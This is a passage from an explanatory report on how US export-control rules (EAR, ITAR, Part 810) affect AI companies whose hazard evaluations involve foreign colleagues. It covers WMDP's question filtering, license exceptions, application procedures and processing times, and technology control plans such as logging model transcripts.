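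Restrictions on who may join the project can have the same effect. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's page *Fundamental research exclusion exemption* treats the exclusion as unavailable to a project that has accepted citizenship limits on its team. A sponsor that insists on an all-American team to avoid export problems may therefore remove the exclusion that would have let foreign students take part lawfully.

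Under the ITAR, federally funded university research is not fundamental research if specific access and dissemination controls apply to the results. Under the EAR, such results can still qualify once the researchers have satisfied the government's controls and are free to publish. A general reminder in the contract to obey export law does not count as a specific control. More generally, the EAR exclusion applies again when publication restrictions expire or the sponsor lifts them.

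The rule on inputs also applies to universities. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, guidance for its own researchers, warns that the exclusion does not automatically cover technical information that a sponsor supplies. In a hazard evaluation, it is unclear whether the model's answers are results of the research or information the company supplied by giving access to its model. They arise during the research, which supports treating them as results. But if the company's terms require the lab to keep them secret, the exclusion does not apply in either case.

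### How WMDP's authors filtered their questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark shows what a team gives up when it publishes a hazard test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The benchmark was meant to let researchers outside the AI companies measure a model's hazardous knowledge and test "unlearning", a technique for removing that knowledge.

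To avoid asking directly for dangerous information, the team wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Domain experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it immediately. Since most concerns were about biology and chemistry, two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers also helped the team assess whether publication would comply with the ITAR and the EAR.

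The legal review mattered most for the ITAR, because posting a question online would not have put technical data in the public domain. The review gives some assurance, but private lawyers cannot bind BIS or DDTC. The experts also judged sensitivity by their own models of the risk, so they may have removed questions that the law would have allowed.

The filtering left 1,520 biology questions in the benchmark, and the team kept 122 sensitive ones as a private set, which let them check how much the public version had lost. They tested two openly available models before and after unlearning. On the public questions, the smaller model's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones in both rounds, and Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a "reasonable proxy" for especially hazardous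 knowledge.

This evidence is useful but limited. It covers only biology and two models that were modest even in 2024, and both question sets are multiple-choice. It shows that the filtered questions track knowledge of the removed ones, but not whether a model could guide someone through a long task. According to the paper, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help much, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous.

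Developers who use the benchmark have to repeat that caution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of one AI model's capabilities and risks, uses WMDP's chemistry questions and notes that they exclude information too sensitive for release. It therefore treats the score as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to develop or deploy a chemical weapon. Because of the filtering, WMDP is a good test for ruling out danger but does a poor job of confirming it.

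*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), in the version published at a machine-learning conference, has 3,668 questions, 489 fewer than the first version. This difference doesn't show how many questions were removed because of export law. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, the team cut some computer-security questions in April 2024 because they were too long, and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse.

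### The cost of keeping questions private

Under the EAR, anyone in the world may study the published questions. Neither the rule on drafts nor the one on fundamental research covers the 122 private questions, because the authors decided not to publish them. This could matter to a team like WMDP's, whose authors worked at institutions in Australia, India and Japan as well as the United States. If a private question contains controlled technology, emailing it to a co-author in Hyderabad is an ordinary export, and showing it to a foreign colleague in California is a deemed export.

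Newer tests need harder questions, which makes full publication less attractive. The post on the Virology Capabilities Test calls expert troubleshooting "inherently dual-use" because the same help serves both medical research and a weapons effort. SecureBio has used the test to assess a model before its release. Questions written to have no answers on the internet cannot qualify for the public information exclusion through earlier publication. A team that keeps such questions private must therefore classify them one by one before showing them to foreign colleagues.

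Researchers often avoid the problem by measuring how much a model helps with similar but benign work, such as making medicines or growing low-risk bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this partly to the fear that conducting or publishing a study of weapons assistance could inadvertently break national security laws or treaties. An international team can usually share the benign work freely, but its members then have to judge how far the results carry over to the dangerous task. If they want to test the dangerous task directly and keep the results private, they need another lawful basis for including foreign colleagues.

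## Which foreign colleagues can see controlled material without a license?

If no exclusion covers a company's controlled information, the company has to consider who will read it. It can usually show biological and chemical technology under the EAR to citizens of most Western countries without a license. For ITAR technical data on the same subjects, it needs the State Department's authorization for almost every foreign colleague. Cyber and nuclear material have separate rules, and the cyber rules are more permissive than one might expect.

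### How the EAR matches an item to a country

BIS gives the reasons for control in each entry on the Commerce Control List, such as CB (chemical and biological weapons), NP (nuclear nonproliferation) or AT (anti-terrorism). Each reason corresponds to a column in the Country Chart, a table that shows which countries require a license for that reason. An entry can have several reasons, as the list reproduced by CustomsMobile explains, so a company has to check every column that applies.

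In a deemed export, a colleague's country is that of his most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If no column of the chart requires a license for that country, the company can show him the technology without asking BIS. Exporters call this "no license required". A license exception applies when the chart does require a license, but a standing permission lets the company share the technology without one if it meets the conditions.

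*Control Policy*, the part of the EAR that explains the columns, puts most biological and chemical technology in CB Column 2, which requires a license for every country except those in Country Group A:3, BIS's list of Australia Group members. The column covers technology for producing or disposing of listed pathogens, most listed toxins and the precursor chemicals in entry 1C350. A Canadian, French or Japanese evaluator can therefore read an unpublished production method for an ordinary listed pathogen without a license. Column 2 also covers help with plants that make the precursors, including training staff and "consultation on specific problems". A transcript in which a model troubleshoots such a plant might fit that description.

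Two toxins in entry 1C351 are in CB Column 1 instead. BIS requires a license to all destinations, "including Australia, Canada, and the United Kingdom", for these toxins, their genetic elements, and the technology for producing or disposing of them. Australia Group nationals therefore have no blanket exemption. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the no-license rule covers "certain" biological technologies, and they think it may be sufficient for labs whose foreign staff come mainly from member countries. That is reasonable if the team keeps questions about the two toxins out of the shared material, which is fairly easy because the toxins' names appear in the question set before anyone runs the test.

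According to the eCFR, exporting a chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a license even when the destination country has joined the treaty. That rule covers only the chemicals themselves, so a company should also check the treaty's technology entry, 1E355, instead of relying on the Australia Group rule.

For nuclear items that BIS controls, NP Column 1 requires a license for every country except the Nuclear Suppliers Group members that BIS lists in Country Group A:4. NP Column 2 covers items that only the United States controls, and requires a license only for China, Macau and a group of countries that raise nuclear concerns. A British evaluator can usually see technology in either column without a license.

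India joined the Australia Group in 2018 but does not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An Indian colleague may therefore be able to read a biological transcript without a license but need one for a nuclear transcript under NP Column 1. The license requirement depends on BIS's own country groups, so the company should confirm India's place in them before sharing either document.

A Chinese colleague needs a license for anything in CB Column 2, because China is not in the Australia Group. For citizens of Cuba and Iran, a company must first check the embargo rules in Part 746 of the EAR, which cover more items than the Commerce Control List. The catch-all rule on weapons end uses can require a license for any foreign colleague, whatever the Country Chart shows.

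### GOV, for foreign government partners

License Exception GOV lets companies send many controlled items to agencies of friendly governments. Bloomfield and colleagues mention it as a way to share technology with foreign agencies that work on counterproliferation or biodefense. The conditions are in the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (15 CFR 740.11).

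License Exception GOV covers items for the official use of an agency of a "cooperating government" within the territory of a cooperating government. The term means the national government of a country in Country Group A:1, or of Singapore or Taiwan. A file that an American lab sends to the AI Security Institute in London fits these terms well. A briefing for a visiting British official in San Francisco fits them less clearly, because of the condition on territory. GOV does not cover a British scientist employed by the lab itself, since he is not a government agency.

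This part of GOV excludes items that BIS controls for nuclear nonproliferation reasons, cyber items that have their own exception, and items that BIS has declared ineligible for a particular part of License Exception STA, another exception for trade with allies. A company that wants to use GOV for a biological file therefore has to check the file's entry against the STA list first.

GOV adds little on biology for the AI Security Institute, because the Australia Group rule already lets most of the material go to Britain. It could be more useful for an agency in Singapore or Taiwan, which are not in the Australia Group, or for material on the two toxins in Column 1, as long as the STA list does not rule the item out.

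GOV also covers U.S. government programs. A federal agency may send controlled items abroad to carry out a lawful program with a foreign government. A private company that exports in support of such a program needs a contract with the agency and written authorization from the agency's head or a delegate. The company cannot use that provision for items that BIS controls for chemical or biological weapons reasons. In a joint biological evaluation with the British government, the agency could send the transcripts itself, but its contractor would need another basis.

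Another provision authorizes the transfer of technology "in furtherance of a contract" between the exporter and a federal agency, if the contract provides for that technology. It does not limit who may receive the technology, and it does not exclude biological or chemical items, apart from certain military technology. An AI company with a federal testing contract might argue that this provision lets its foreign staff work on the project. That argument would depend heavily on one sentence, so the company should ask BIS before relying on it.

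GOV's provisions for international inspectors are too narrow to help much. The International Atomic Energy Agency can receive equipment and software for its safeguards work, but the paragraph allowing this does not mention technology. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can receive controlled technology, including through conversations in the United States, but only for their training and inspections.

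### ACE, for cyber items

License Exception ACE is the most useful exception for an evaluation team because it expressly authorizes deemed exports. The eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* lists the "cybersecurity items" it covers, including the tools in entry 4D004 and the technology for intrusion software in entry 4E001. A transcript that explains a working exploit would often fall within that list.

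ACE does not authorize deemed exports to nationals of countries in Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran and Cuba. It also excludes most "government end users" from Group D countries, which BIS lists for national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargo concerns. These end users include government-operated research institutions and anyone acting on a government's behalf.

China is in Group D. A company generally cannot use ACE to send an exploit tool to a private technology firm in Beijing, but the restriction on private recipients does not apply to deemed exports. A Chinese engineer who works for an American AI company in San Francisco can therefore read the exploit transcript, as long as he is not acting for a Chinese government body. If he is on leave from a state research institute, the company should find out whether the institute still employs him.

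Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) says that EAR exceptions let companies release some technology to nationals of partner countries, but that no comparable exception covers nationals of China. That is true of the biological and chemical material in CB Column 2, but the text of ACE treats Chinese nationals more leniently for cyber items.

ACE is also unavailable if the company knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against an information system without its owner's authorization. This does not rule out an evaluation on the lab's own practice machines, because the lab owns them. It would rule out ACE if the team knew that a colleague planned to try the exploit on someone else's live system without the owner's permission.

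### The ITAR exemptions

The ITAR has no equivalent of the Country Chart. A company needs authorization for each release of technical data to a foreign person unless a specific exemption applies, and the exemptions for close allies are mainly meant for defense trade between governments and registered companies. The State Department's 2026 overhaul may have changed some of these exemptions, so a company should check the current text before acting on any of the following.

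The exemption in section 126.5 covers exports to Canada for certain users. According to a note reproduced by FindLaw, the exporter must get a license if it knows that the user will not be a "qualified Canadian-registered person", which means a person or business registered in Canada to handle controlled goods. Canadian citizenship alone does not qualify a biologist who works for an American company.

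Even a registered Canadian testing firm could not use the Canadian exemption to receive a transcript containing technical data on biological agents. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) excludes from the exemption classified articles and services in every category of the Munitions List, as well as technical data on any excluded article. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the exemptions for Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom all leave out controlled information about biological agents.

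**Australia and the United Kingdom.** Section 126.7 is newer and broader. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) created it as part of AUKUS, the security partnership among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia and the United Kingdom first had to show that their controls were comparable to the American ones. Walker-Munro's *A missed opportunity* (2024) examines this requirement from the perspective of Australian universities.

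The eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* requires the activity to be to or within the territory of the three countries, which a meeting in San Francisco would satisfy. The sender and the recipient must each be one of the following:

- a U.S. person registered with DDTC and eligible to export
- a national government department or agency of one of the three countries
- an "Authorized User", meaning an Australian or British party on a list that DDTC publishes

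A British scientist whom an American lab hires directly normally fits none of these descriptions. The lab can be a registered U.S. person, but the scientist receiving the data is neither a U.S. person nor a government department. If he worked for a British testing firm on the Authorized User list, the firm could qualify. In its final rule of December 2025, the State Department counted more than 700 Authorized Users and confirmed that British national departments qualify without being on the list. That should include the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government ministry.

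Even an eligible recipient cannot use the exemption to receive anything on its Excluded Technology List. In the same final rule, the State Department explained that the list excludes technical data for all articles in Category XVI, which covers nuclear weapons. Some other categories are only partly excluded, because an entry excludes only what its description covers, according to CustomsMobile's *Excluded Technology List*. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the controlled information on biological agents is excluded. A compliance officer with a transcript about chemical agents or detection equipment should compare it with the description for that item rather than assume that the list excludes all or none of Category XIV.

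The State Department checked three months of license requests for Australia and the United Kingdom against the list and found that about 18% were ineligible for the exemption. So the exemption works for most ordinary defense trade with the two countries. The figure does not measure how often the exemption would help an evaluation team, whose questions focus on the weapons the list is most likely to exclude.

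**Staff of foreign partners.** Section 126.18 lets foreign organizations that are already authorized to hold technical data share it with employees of other nationalities. According to Just Security, the organization must either rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties. Under this approach, nationality alone does not rule an employee out.

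A Briton who used to be an Iranian citizen might be able to read unclassified ITAR data at an approved British firm in London after that screening. If an American lab hired her in San Francisco, the same exemption would not help, because it applies only to the foreign organization's employees.

**University employees.** Section 125.4(b)(10) is the exemption closest to an evaluator's situation, but only universities can use it. It lets an American institution of higher learning disclose unclassified technical data in the United States to a foreign person who is its genuine, full-time, regular employee. The employee's permanent home must be in the United States throughout the employment, and the employee must not be a national of a proscribed country. The university must also tell the employee in writing not to pass the data to other foreign persons without DDTC's approval.

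Unlike the fundamental-research exclusion, this exemption does not depend on an intention to publish. An AI company could in principle give an ITAR-controlled transcript to an American university, which could show it to a Canadian virologist on its full-time staff. The university could not use the exemption for a visiting fellow or a doctoral student, since neither is normally a full-time regular employee. The company cannot use the exemption for its own Canadian virologist, even if she does the same work. The exemption also excludes classified data, so it does not apply to a nuclear transcript that contains Restricted Data.

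### Proscribed countries

Section 126.1 of the ITAR lists the countries to which the State Department has a policy of denying defense exports. China, Iran, Cuba and North Korea have long been on it. The policy allows no general exceptions for some countries, but for others the section lists the kinds of export State may still approve. The department adds and removes countries as its foreign policy changes, so an old copy of the list is unreliable.

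The company has little prospect of getting a license for a national of a listed country, such as China or Iran, and most of the ITAR's exemptions are unavailable for these countries. Former citizens face the same obstacles, because the ITAR counts former citizenship.

Section 126.1 also requires anyone who knows of an actual or proposed transfer to a proscribed country to inform DDTC immediately. If a lab discovers that a Chinese colleague has read ITAR technical data, it must report this even if it considers the colleague trustworthy.

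### The Part 810 route for nuclear work

Part 810, the Energy Department's rule on unclassified nuclear technology, lists countries, including Canada and the United Kingdom, to which companies may transfer much of that technology under a standing "general authorization". A company can usually discuss ordinary civilian reactor technology with citizens of listed countries without applying for permission. The Energy Department does not treat U.S. permanent residents as foreign nationals for this purpose.

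Section 810.6 provides a separate route for employees from countries that are not on the list. The employee must work lawfully for a U.S. employer, sign a confidentiality agreement and have unescorted access to a facility licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, such as a power reactor. The employer must also report to the Energy Department. These conditions suit engineers at nuclear plants, but evaluators at an AI company seldom have such access, so they will rarely qualify.

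Neither form of general authorization covers the most sensitive technology, such as uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. A company needs specific authorization to share this technology, even with a Canadian or British colleague. Hazard evaluations are most likely to test these subjects because they are the parts of civilian nuclear technology closest to weapons. Part 810 does not authorize access to Restricted Data.

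### Five colleagues and two documents

Suppose five people work for an AI company in San Francisco, all but the first on temporary visas, and the company has two controlled documents. One contains an unpublished method for producing an ordinary listed pathogen. BIS controls that method under 1E001 and CB Column 2. The other document contains unclassified ITAR technical data on a biological agent in Category XIV.

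| Colleague | Production method (EAR) | Technical data (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent resident born in Iran | No license, because she is a U.S. person | No license, because she is a U.S. person |
| Canadian citizen | No license | DDTC authorization needed |
| Indian citizen | No license, if BIS lists India in Country Group A:3 | DDTC authorization needed |
| Chinese citizen | BIS license needed | DDTC authorization needed, with a policy of denial |
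| British citizen, formerly Iranian | No license, because BIS treats her as British | DDTC authorization needed, with a policy of denial because of Iran |

If the production method concerned one of the two toxins in CB Column 1, the company would need a BIS license to share it with anyone except the permanent resident. If the Canadian lived in the United States and worked full-time for an American university, the university could probably show him the ITAR document without applying to DDTC.

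The table applies only after someone has classified both documents. The Canadian can read a new transcript without a license only after a U.S. person has confirmed that it contains no ITAR data.

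## How is a license obtained, and how long does it take?

Each license application covers one named person. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, so a company that applies on the first day of a three-week test will probably get its answer after the test has ended. It can apply months ahead, but it then has to describe information that the test has not yet produced.

### Applying to BIS

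Suppose the San Francisco company wants its Chinese biologist, who is on an H-1B visa, to read the unpublished method for producing an ordinary listed pathogen. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) describes how to apply for a license. The company files online, and the *United States Code, Title 50* forbids a fee, so the main cost is staff and lawyers' time.

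Each application covers one foreign person. If an application lists several, BIS returns it without acting on it. A team with four Chinese evaluators therefore needs four licenses, even if all four will read the same material.

The company uploads the biologist's passport, visa and work authorization, all of which must be current. It also sends a resume, much more detailed than a normal job applicant's, that lists her place of birth, every citizenship and permanent residency she holds, and her schools, jobs, publications and military service, and explains any gaps. BIS uses this history to assess the risk that the technology will reach unauthorized people or uses. The company can also use an optional section to mention unusual skills, which could help a specialist who is hard to replace.

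Some employers worry that collecting such details would break anti-discrimination rules. BIS answers in its *Deemed Export FAQs* that the information normally comes from a resume or the company's own background checks.

The company identifies the technology by its entry on the Commerce Control List, here 1E001. In a letter of explanation, it tells BIS where the biologist will see the technology, in what form, and what she will do with it. BIS warns that "for research purposes" is not a sufficient description. The company must also define the limits of what it will show her and attach its technology control plan, the written procedures that keep other foreign colleagues away from the material.

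BIS wrote these instructions mainly for manufacturers. It asks, where applicable, for the size and output capacity of whatever the technology will produce. Its example is an employee who oversees a production line. An evaluation team produces no pathogen, so the company would have to explain that the biologist needs the method to check a model's answers against it.

BIS then consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State as appropriate. If the departments disagree, the application goes to an interagency Operating Committee. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*, the committee reviewed 614 cases that year and sent 45 to a panel of assistant secretaries. BIS processed almost 38,000 applications in the same year, so such disputes are uncommon.

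BIS's policy is to approve a deemed export license if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. The standard conditions require the biologist to certify in writing that she will not pass the technology on without first getting any authorization the EAR requires. The company must report every year on her immigration and employment status, but the reports stop if she gets a green card.

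The guidelines do not set a fixed length for the license, but the yearly reports imply that it can last several years. It is valid only while the biologist's visa and work authorization are.

### Applying to DDTC

To let the Canadian colleague read the ITAR document, the company applies to DDTC on a form called the DSP-5. DDTC's *Licensing of Foreign Persons Employed by a U.S. Person* (2012) explains the procedure, but the State Department's 2026 overhaul of the ITAR may have changed parts of it.

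The company sends a cover letter, the Canadian's passport and work authorization, his resume, a job description, and a detailed description of the technical data, with copies "as necessary". BIS accepts a nominal value of one dollar on its form, but an ITAR license needs a real figure, and Torres Trade Law's *Guide To Foreign Person "Deemed Export" Licenses* (2021) tells employers to use the employee's salary. The firm also advises them to prepare a map of the building with photographs of the employee's workspace, and to consider whether he could do his job without seeing controlled material.

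The Canadian must sign a nondisclosure agreement that uses DDTC's wording, and the company keeps it on file. In it he promises to report any technical data he accidentally receives and isn't authorized to see. Classified technical data requires a different form, the DSP-85, with the same supporting documents and another signed certificate.

DDTC once required some employers to obtain both a DSP-5 and a technical assistance agreement, a DDTC-approved contract under which an American company helps foreign persons with military items. In 2012 DDTC decided that this "double" licensing was redundant for employees, so a single DSP-5 now covers both the data an employee receives and the work he does with it.

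The company may still need an agreement to work with other organizations. Thompson Hine's *DDTC Releases Updated Guidelines for Preparing Agreements* (2022) lists providing a defense service among the activities that require one. If the company provided such a service to a testing firm in London, and no exemption applied, it would need an agreement with the firm. If the Canadian then worked directly with the firm's staff, the agreement would have to identify his nationality.

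The DSP-5 route is for regular employees, whom only the American company pays, insures, promotes and can dismiss. A scientist on loan from a foreign institute does not qualify, even if he works with the team every day.

A DSP-5 for an employee in the United States lasts four years or until his authorized stay ends, whichever comes first. It remains valid if he renews his work authorization without a gap. If he will stay in the job after the license expires, the company must apply for a renewal at least 60 days before the expiration date.

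The Chinese biologist could in theory apply through the same form, but the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for nationals of proscribed countries. Just Security expects labs will in practice have to exclude such employees from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, but not from general use of the models.

### The certification on the visa petition

An employer has to consider export law before a foreign specialist starts work. To hire someone on an H-1B or O-1A visa, or to transfer an employee from a foreign office on an L-1 visa, it files Form I-129 with U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services. On the form, the employer certifies that it has reviewed the EAR and the ITAR. It also certifies either that it needs no license to release technology or technical data to the person, or that it needs one and will keep the person away from the controlled material until it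 has the license.

The certification is a promise to the immigration authorities, and making it does not start a license application. An employer can truthfully choose the second statement and still hire the person. That statement would be accurate for the Chinese biologist if the company already planned to show her the production method.

Before the job begins, the employer certifies whether a license is needed. Suppose a company hires a Chinese engineer to improve its training software and certifies that he needs no license. A year later, it asks him to help grade a biological evaluation. The certification was based on his original job, so the company now needs a license before he sees controlled answers. To avoid this problem, whoever completes the form should ask the evaluation team whether it expects to use the new employee.

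The certification does not apply to every visa category. Employers don't make it for Canadians working under TN status, which is for professionals from Canada and Mexico, but the deemed export rules still apply to these workers.

If the employee is still abroad, the company also has to wait for his visa before it can file a complete BIS application, because BIS requires copies of a valid visa and work authorization. DDTC's instructions allow for an employee who has not yet entered the United States, so the company can apply for his DSP-5 sooner.

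### How long BIS takes

The table shows how BIS's average processing time has changed. The 2014 figures come from the trade-law site Export Law Blog, and the rest come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal years 2022, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 report gives processing times by calendar year.

| Period | Applications processed | Denied | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 31,000 | 321 | 23 days |
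| Fiscal 2022 | 40,765 | 780 | 37 days |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 580 | 38 days |
| 2024 | Not given | Not given | 60 days |
| 2025 | About 30,500 | Not given | 62 days |

BIS processed about as many applications in 2025 as in 2014 but took almost three times as long, so the number of applications does not explain the slowdown. BIS points out that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025, but the average review already took 60 days in 2024.

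BIS emphasizes that 62 days is well within a 90-day statutory benchmark. In *United States Code, Title 50*, Congress also says that BIS should make its best efforts to process applications generally within 30 days, but this is a nonbinding goal.

Companies describe much longer waits. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports a July 2026 survey of 31 companies by the US-China Business Council, a trade group. Two thirds reported licenses pending for at least three months, and 31% reported licenses pending for one to two years. Thirty-five percent complained of delays in deemed export licenses, and some described unjustified rejections that made it harder to recruit foreign nationals or staff research projects.

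The survey is weak evidence about how common delays are. The council's members want easier trade with China, and companies with stuck applications have more reason to answer. The deemed-export figure appears to come from only 20 respondents, so it would represent seven companies. Zheng compares BIS's average of 62 days in 2025 with 38 in 2023 and presents the delays as a problem of the second Trump administration. BIS's figure for 2024 suggests that most of the increase came before that administration took office.

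The survey and BIS's average can both be accurate. BIS averages only the applications it has processed, so one that has been pending for 18 months is not yet counted. The average also combines routine cases with difficult ones. A Chinese biologist's request to read about a listed pathogen is probably difficult, so her employer should not plan on a decision in 62 days.

The figures in the table are not specific to deemed exports, and most concern other kinds of exports, such as aircraft parts. BIS publishes separate statistics on deemed export licensing, but those listed on its website cover 2018 to 2022, before processing slowed. DDTC runs a separate licensing system, so the averages in the table do not show how long a DSP-5 takes.

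### How often BIS refuses

BIS denies few applications. In fiscal 2023 it approved 85%, denied 2% and returned 13% without action. The approval rate was higher for chemical and biological items on the Australia Group's list, at about 93% in fiscal 2022, when BIS approved 4,428 applications, denied 33 and returned 292. These figures also cover shipments of chemicals and equipment, so they give only a rough idea of how BIS would treat an application to let a biologist read a transcript.

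The approval rate also overstates an applicant's chances. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* explains that most firms do not spend time and money on applications they expect BIS to deny. An AI company that assumes BIS will deny a license for its Chinese biologist may assign an American to the test instead, and no statistic records that decision.

Applicants with ties to organizations on the Entity List are particularly unlikely to get a license. BIS reports that it granted only 16 new licenses to listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. A company therefore has little hope of licensing a visiting researcher who still works for a listed organization.

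Returned applications matter more to a well-prepared company than denials. In fiscal 2023, BIS returned almost nine times as many applications as it denied. Listing two people on one form is enough to get an application returned. The company then has to file again while the test goes ahead without the foreign employee. Just Security notes that the employee must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending.

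### Can a company apply before the test?

A company that tests every new model with the same staff can get their licenses in advance. If its Canadian evaluator has a four-year DSP-5, he can work on every evaluation within the license's scope during that period, and the company waits only once. Comparing a license that takes 62 days to get with a three-week test therefore overstates the delay for a permanent team. The comparison is fair for a company's first test, a recent hire, or an outside specialist needed for one model.

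Applying in advance works best for documents that already exist. The team usually writes its questions and grading rubric before the test, so the company can classify them, describe them to BIS and attach copies for DDTC. A license covering the rubric would let the Chinese biologist help check the expected answers.

The model's answers are harder to license because the company can't attach a copy to its application. It could describe them by category, for example as technology under 1E001 for producing the pathogens named in the question set. BIS seems to allow this in its guidelines, since it asks for an entry number and says that several short sentences may be enough to describe the type of technology. But it also asks the company to limit precisely what the person will see.

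The company has to decide how broadly to describe the technology in its application. If it names only the pathogens in the questions, an answer that involves another listed pathogen may fall outside the license. If it asks for all technology under 1E001, the reviewers have to consider the risk of giving one person access to production methods for every item that entry covers, and they may deny the license or add conditions.

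Even a broad BIS license does not authorize the release of ITAR technical data, which could appear unexpectedly in an answer. The license is therefore useful for letting the Chinese biologist read transcripts that a U.S. person has already checked, but letting her question the model herself is risky. If one reply contained ITAR data, the company would have released it to her without an authorization it had no realistic prospect of obtaining.

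The Canadian is in a better position because he needs no BIS license for most biological technology and can apply for a DSP-5. With the DSP-5, he could question the model himself, as long as its answers stayed within the data the company had described to DDTC. If an answer went further, DDTC would treat his access as a reportable violation. The company therefore needs a U.S. person to review his sessions even with the license.

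A company that cannot classify its own material can ask BIS for an official classification, but this takes longer than getting a license. BIS took an average of 201 days to respond in fiscal 2023, up from 141 the year before.

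## How can a team with foreign members be organized to need fewer licenses?

A company needs fewer licenses if it limits which colleagues see the few documents that may be controlled. It describes these limits in a technology control plan. The plan does not replace a license that the law requires, so if a foreign colleague's job involves reading material that needs authorization for their country, the company must still get that authorization first.

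A plan that limits who reads each document can reduce the number of licenses a company needs. If all five colleagues in San Francisco read both controlled documents, the company needs one license from BIS, for the Chinese citizen, and four authorizations from DDTC, two of which the State Department has a policy of denying. If the plan keeps the production method from the Chinese citizen and lets only the Iranian-born permanent resident and the Canadian read the ITAR document, the company needs one authorization, for the Canadian. If the Canadian does not read the ITAR document either, the company needs none.

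### The six elements of a plan

BIS requires a technology control plan with every deemed export application. Its older FAQs list six elements it looks for in a plan but don't explain what each should contain. The ITAR is "largely silent" on exact security measures, according to the University of South Alabama's *Technology Control Plans Best Practices*, so a team with ITAR material can start from the same list.

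The additions on logging and screening in the table below follow Just Security's advice to AI labs. The others are inferences from how hazard evaluations work.

| Element | What an ordinary plan contains | What an AI lab needs to add |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | Senior officials who answer for compliance | An official who can halt a test or hold back its results |
| Physical security | Locked rooms and shielded screens | Reading rooms for transcripts, and rules for remote work |
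| Information security | Access lists and records of who opened which file | Logs of prompts and outputs |
| Personnel screening | Checks of immigration status and government lists | Deeper checks on evaluators and on people who can reach a model's weights |
| Training | How to recognize and handle controlled information | When to stop a conversation with the model |
| Self-evaluation | Regular audits | A second expert reading of some transcripts already cleared for sharing |

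Management's commitment to export compliance matters most just before a launch, when stopping a test could delay a product. BIS's standard license conditions make the company's senior export control officials responsible for the foreign employee's compliance, so the company should give those officials the power to stop a test.

Tennessee Tech's *Export Control Technology Control Plan Template* tells researchers to keep unauthorized people from seeing project data, for instance by working in secured laboratories. Some AI companies already have secured rooms where evaluators could read transcripts, though they built them to keep out spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other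 staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These rooms would achieve little if staff could also open the transcripts on a laptop at home.

A company also has to keep its plan up to date. Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans* tells researchers to consult the university's research security office before changing the personnel, access, facilities or technology that a plan covers. An AI lab should treat each new model as a change of technology, because a stronger model may output controlled information that the previous one could not.

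University templates treat the technology control plan and the deemed export license as separate. At Texas A&M University, the export administrator helps decide which foreign nationals may take part in a project and considers whether to seek a deemed export license or use an exception. The *Sample Technology Control Plan (TCP)*, which the Defense Security Service once offered to military contractors, warns that disclosing classified information to a foreign employee is an export under the ITAR and needs the State Department's approval.

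### Logging what the model writes

Under an ordinary plan, a company protects existing files, such as drawings, by classifying them, putting them in a restricted folder and recording who opens them. This is not enough for an AI lab, because a foreign engineer who has never opened a controlled file can ask an internal model a question and receive controlled text in reply. According to Just Security, internal models may also be more capable than the public versions and may lack the safeguards that the company adds before release.

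In its July 2026 article on vetting, Just Security argues that labs should log the prompts employees write and the answers they receive. These logs discourage misuse, help the company find violations, and give it a record to use if it decides to report one to the government.

The log should include any reasoning the model writes before its answer, the output of any tools it uses, and the user's immigration status at the time, since that can change. If a colleague gets a green card in March, the company doesn't need a license to show her transcripts from April, but an unlicensed release to her in February is still a violation.

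The log will probably become the lab's largest collection of possibly controlled text. A foreign security engineer with access to it could read every transcript that the plan keeps from foreign evaluators, and under the ITAR, giving the engineer a password could by itself require authorization. The company should therefore have U.S. persons administer the log, or encrypt it so that the administrators cannot read it.

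Logging cannot prevent a violation, because the controlled answer is already on the user's screen when the log records it. Logging may be enough for most employees, whose work will seldom produce such an answer, but hazard evaluators are trying to produce one. If the questions are fixed in advance, it is safer to run them all at once, store the answers unread, and have a U.S. person review them before any foreign colleague does. This method does not work for long conversations in which the evaluator reads each answer before choosing the next question, and these tests depend most on a specialist's judgment.

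Reviewing every answer is also slow because an expert needs hours to classify a transcript. If a test produces 500 transcripts and each takes two hours, one reader needs 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The team would then wait longer for its own reviewer than for an average BIS license. It can shorten the wait by reviewing only the transcripts that a foreign colleague needs to see. Software can also flag risky passages, but it cannot classify text reliably, so a person still has to read the transcripts it does not flag.

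### Matching the checks to the access

Personnel screening can range from a passport check to a full background investigation. Khawam, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, proposes in Just Security that labs scale the checks to the harm each person's access could cause, as the federal government does for its own jobs.

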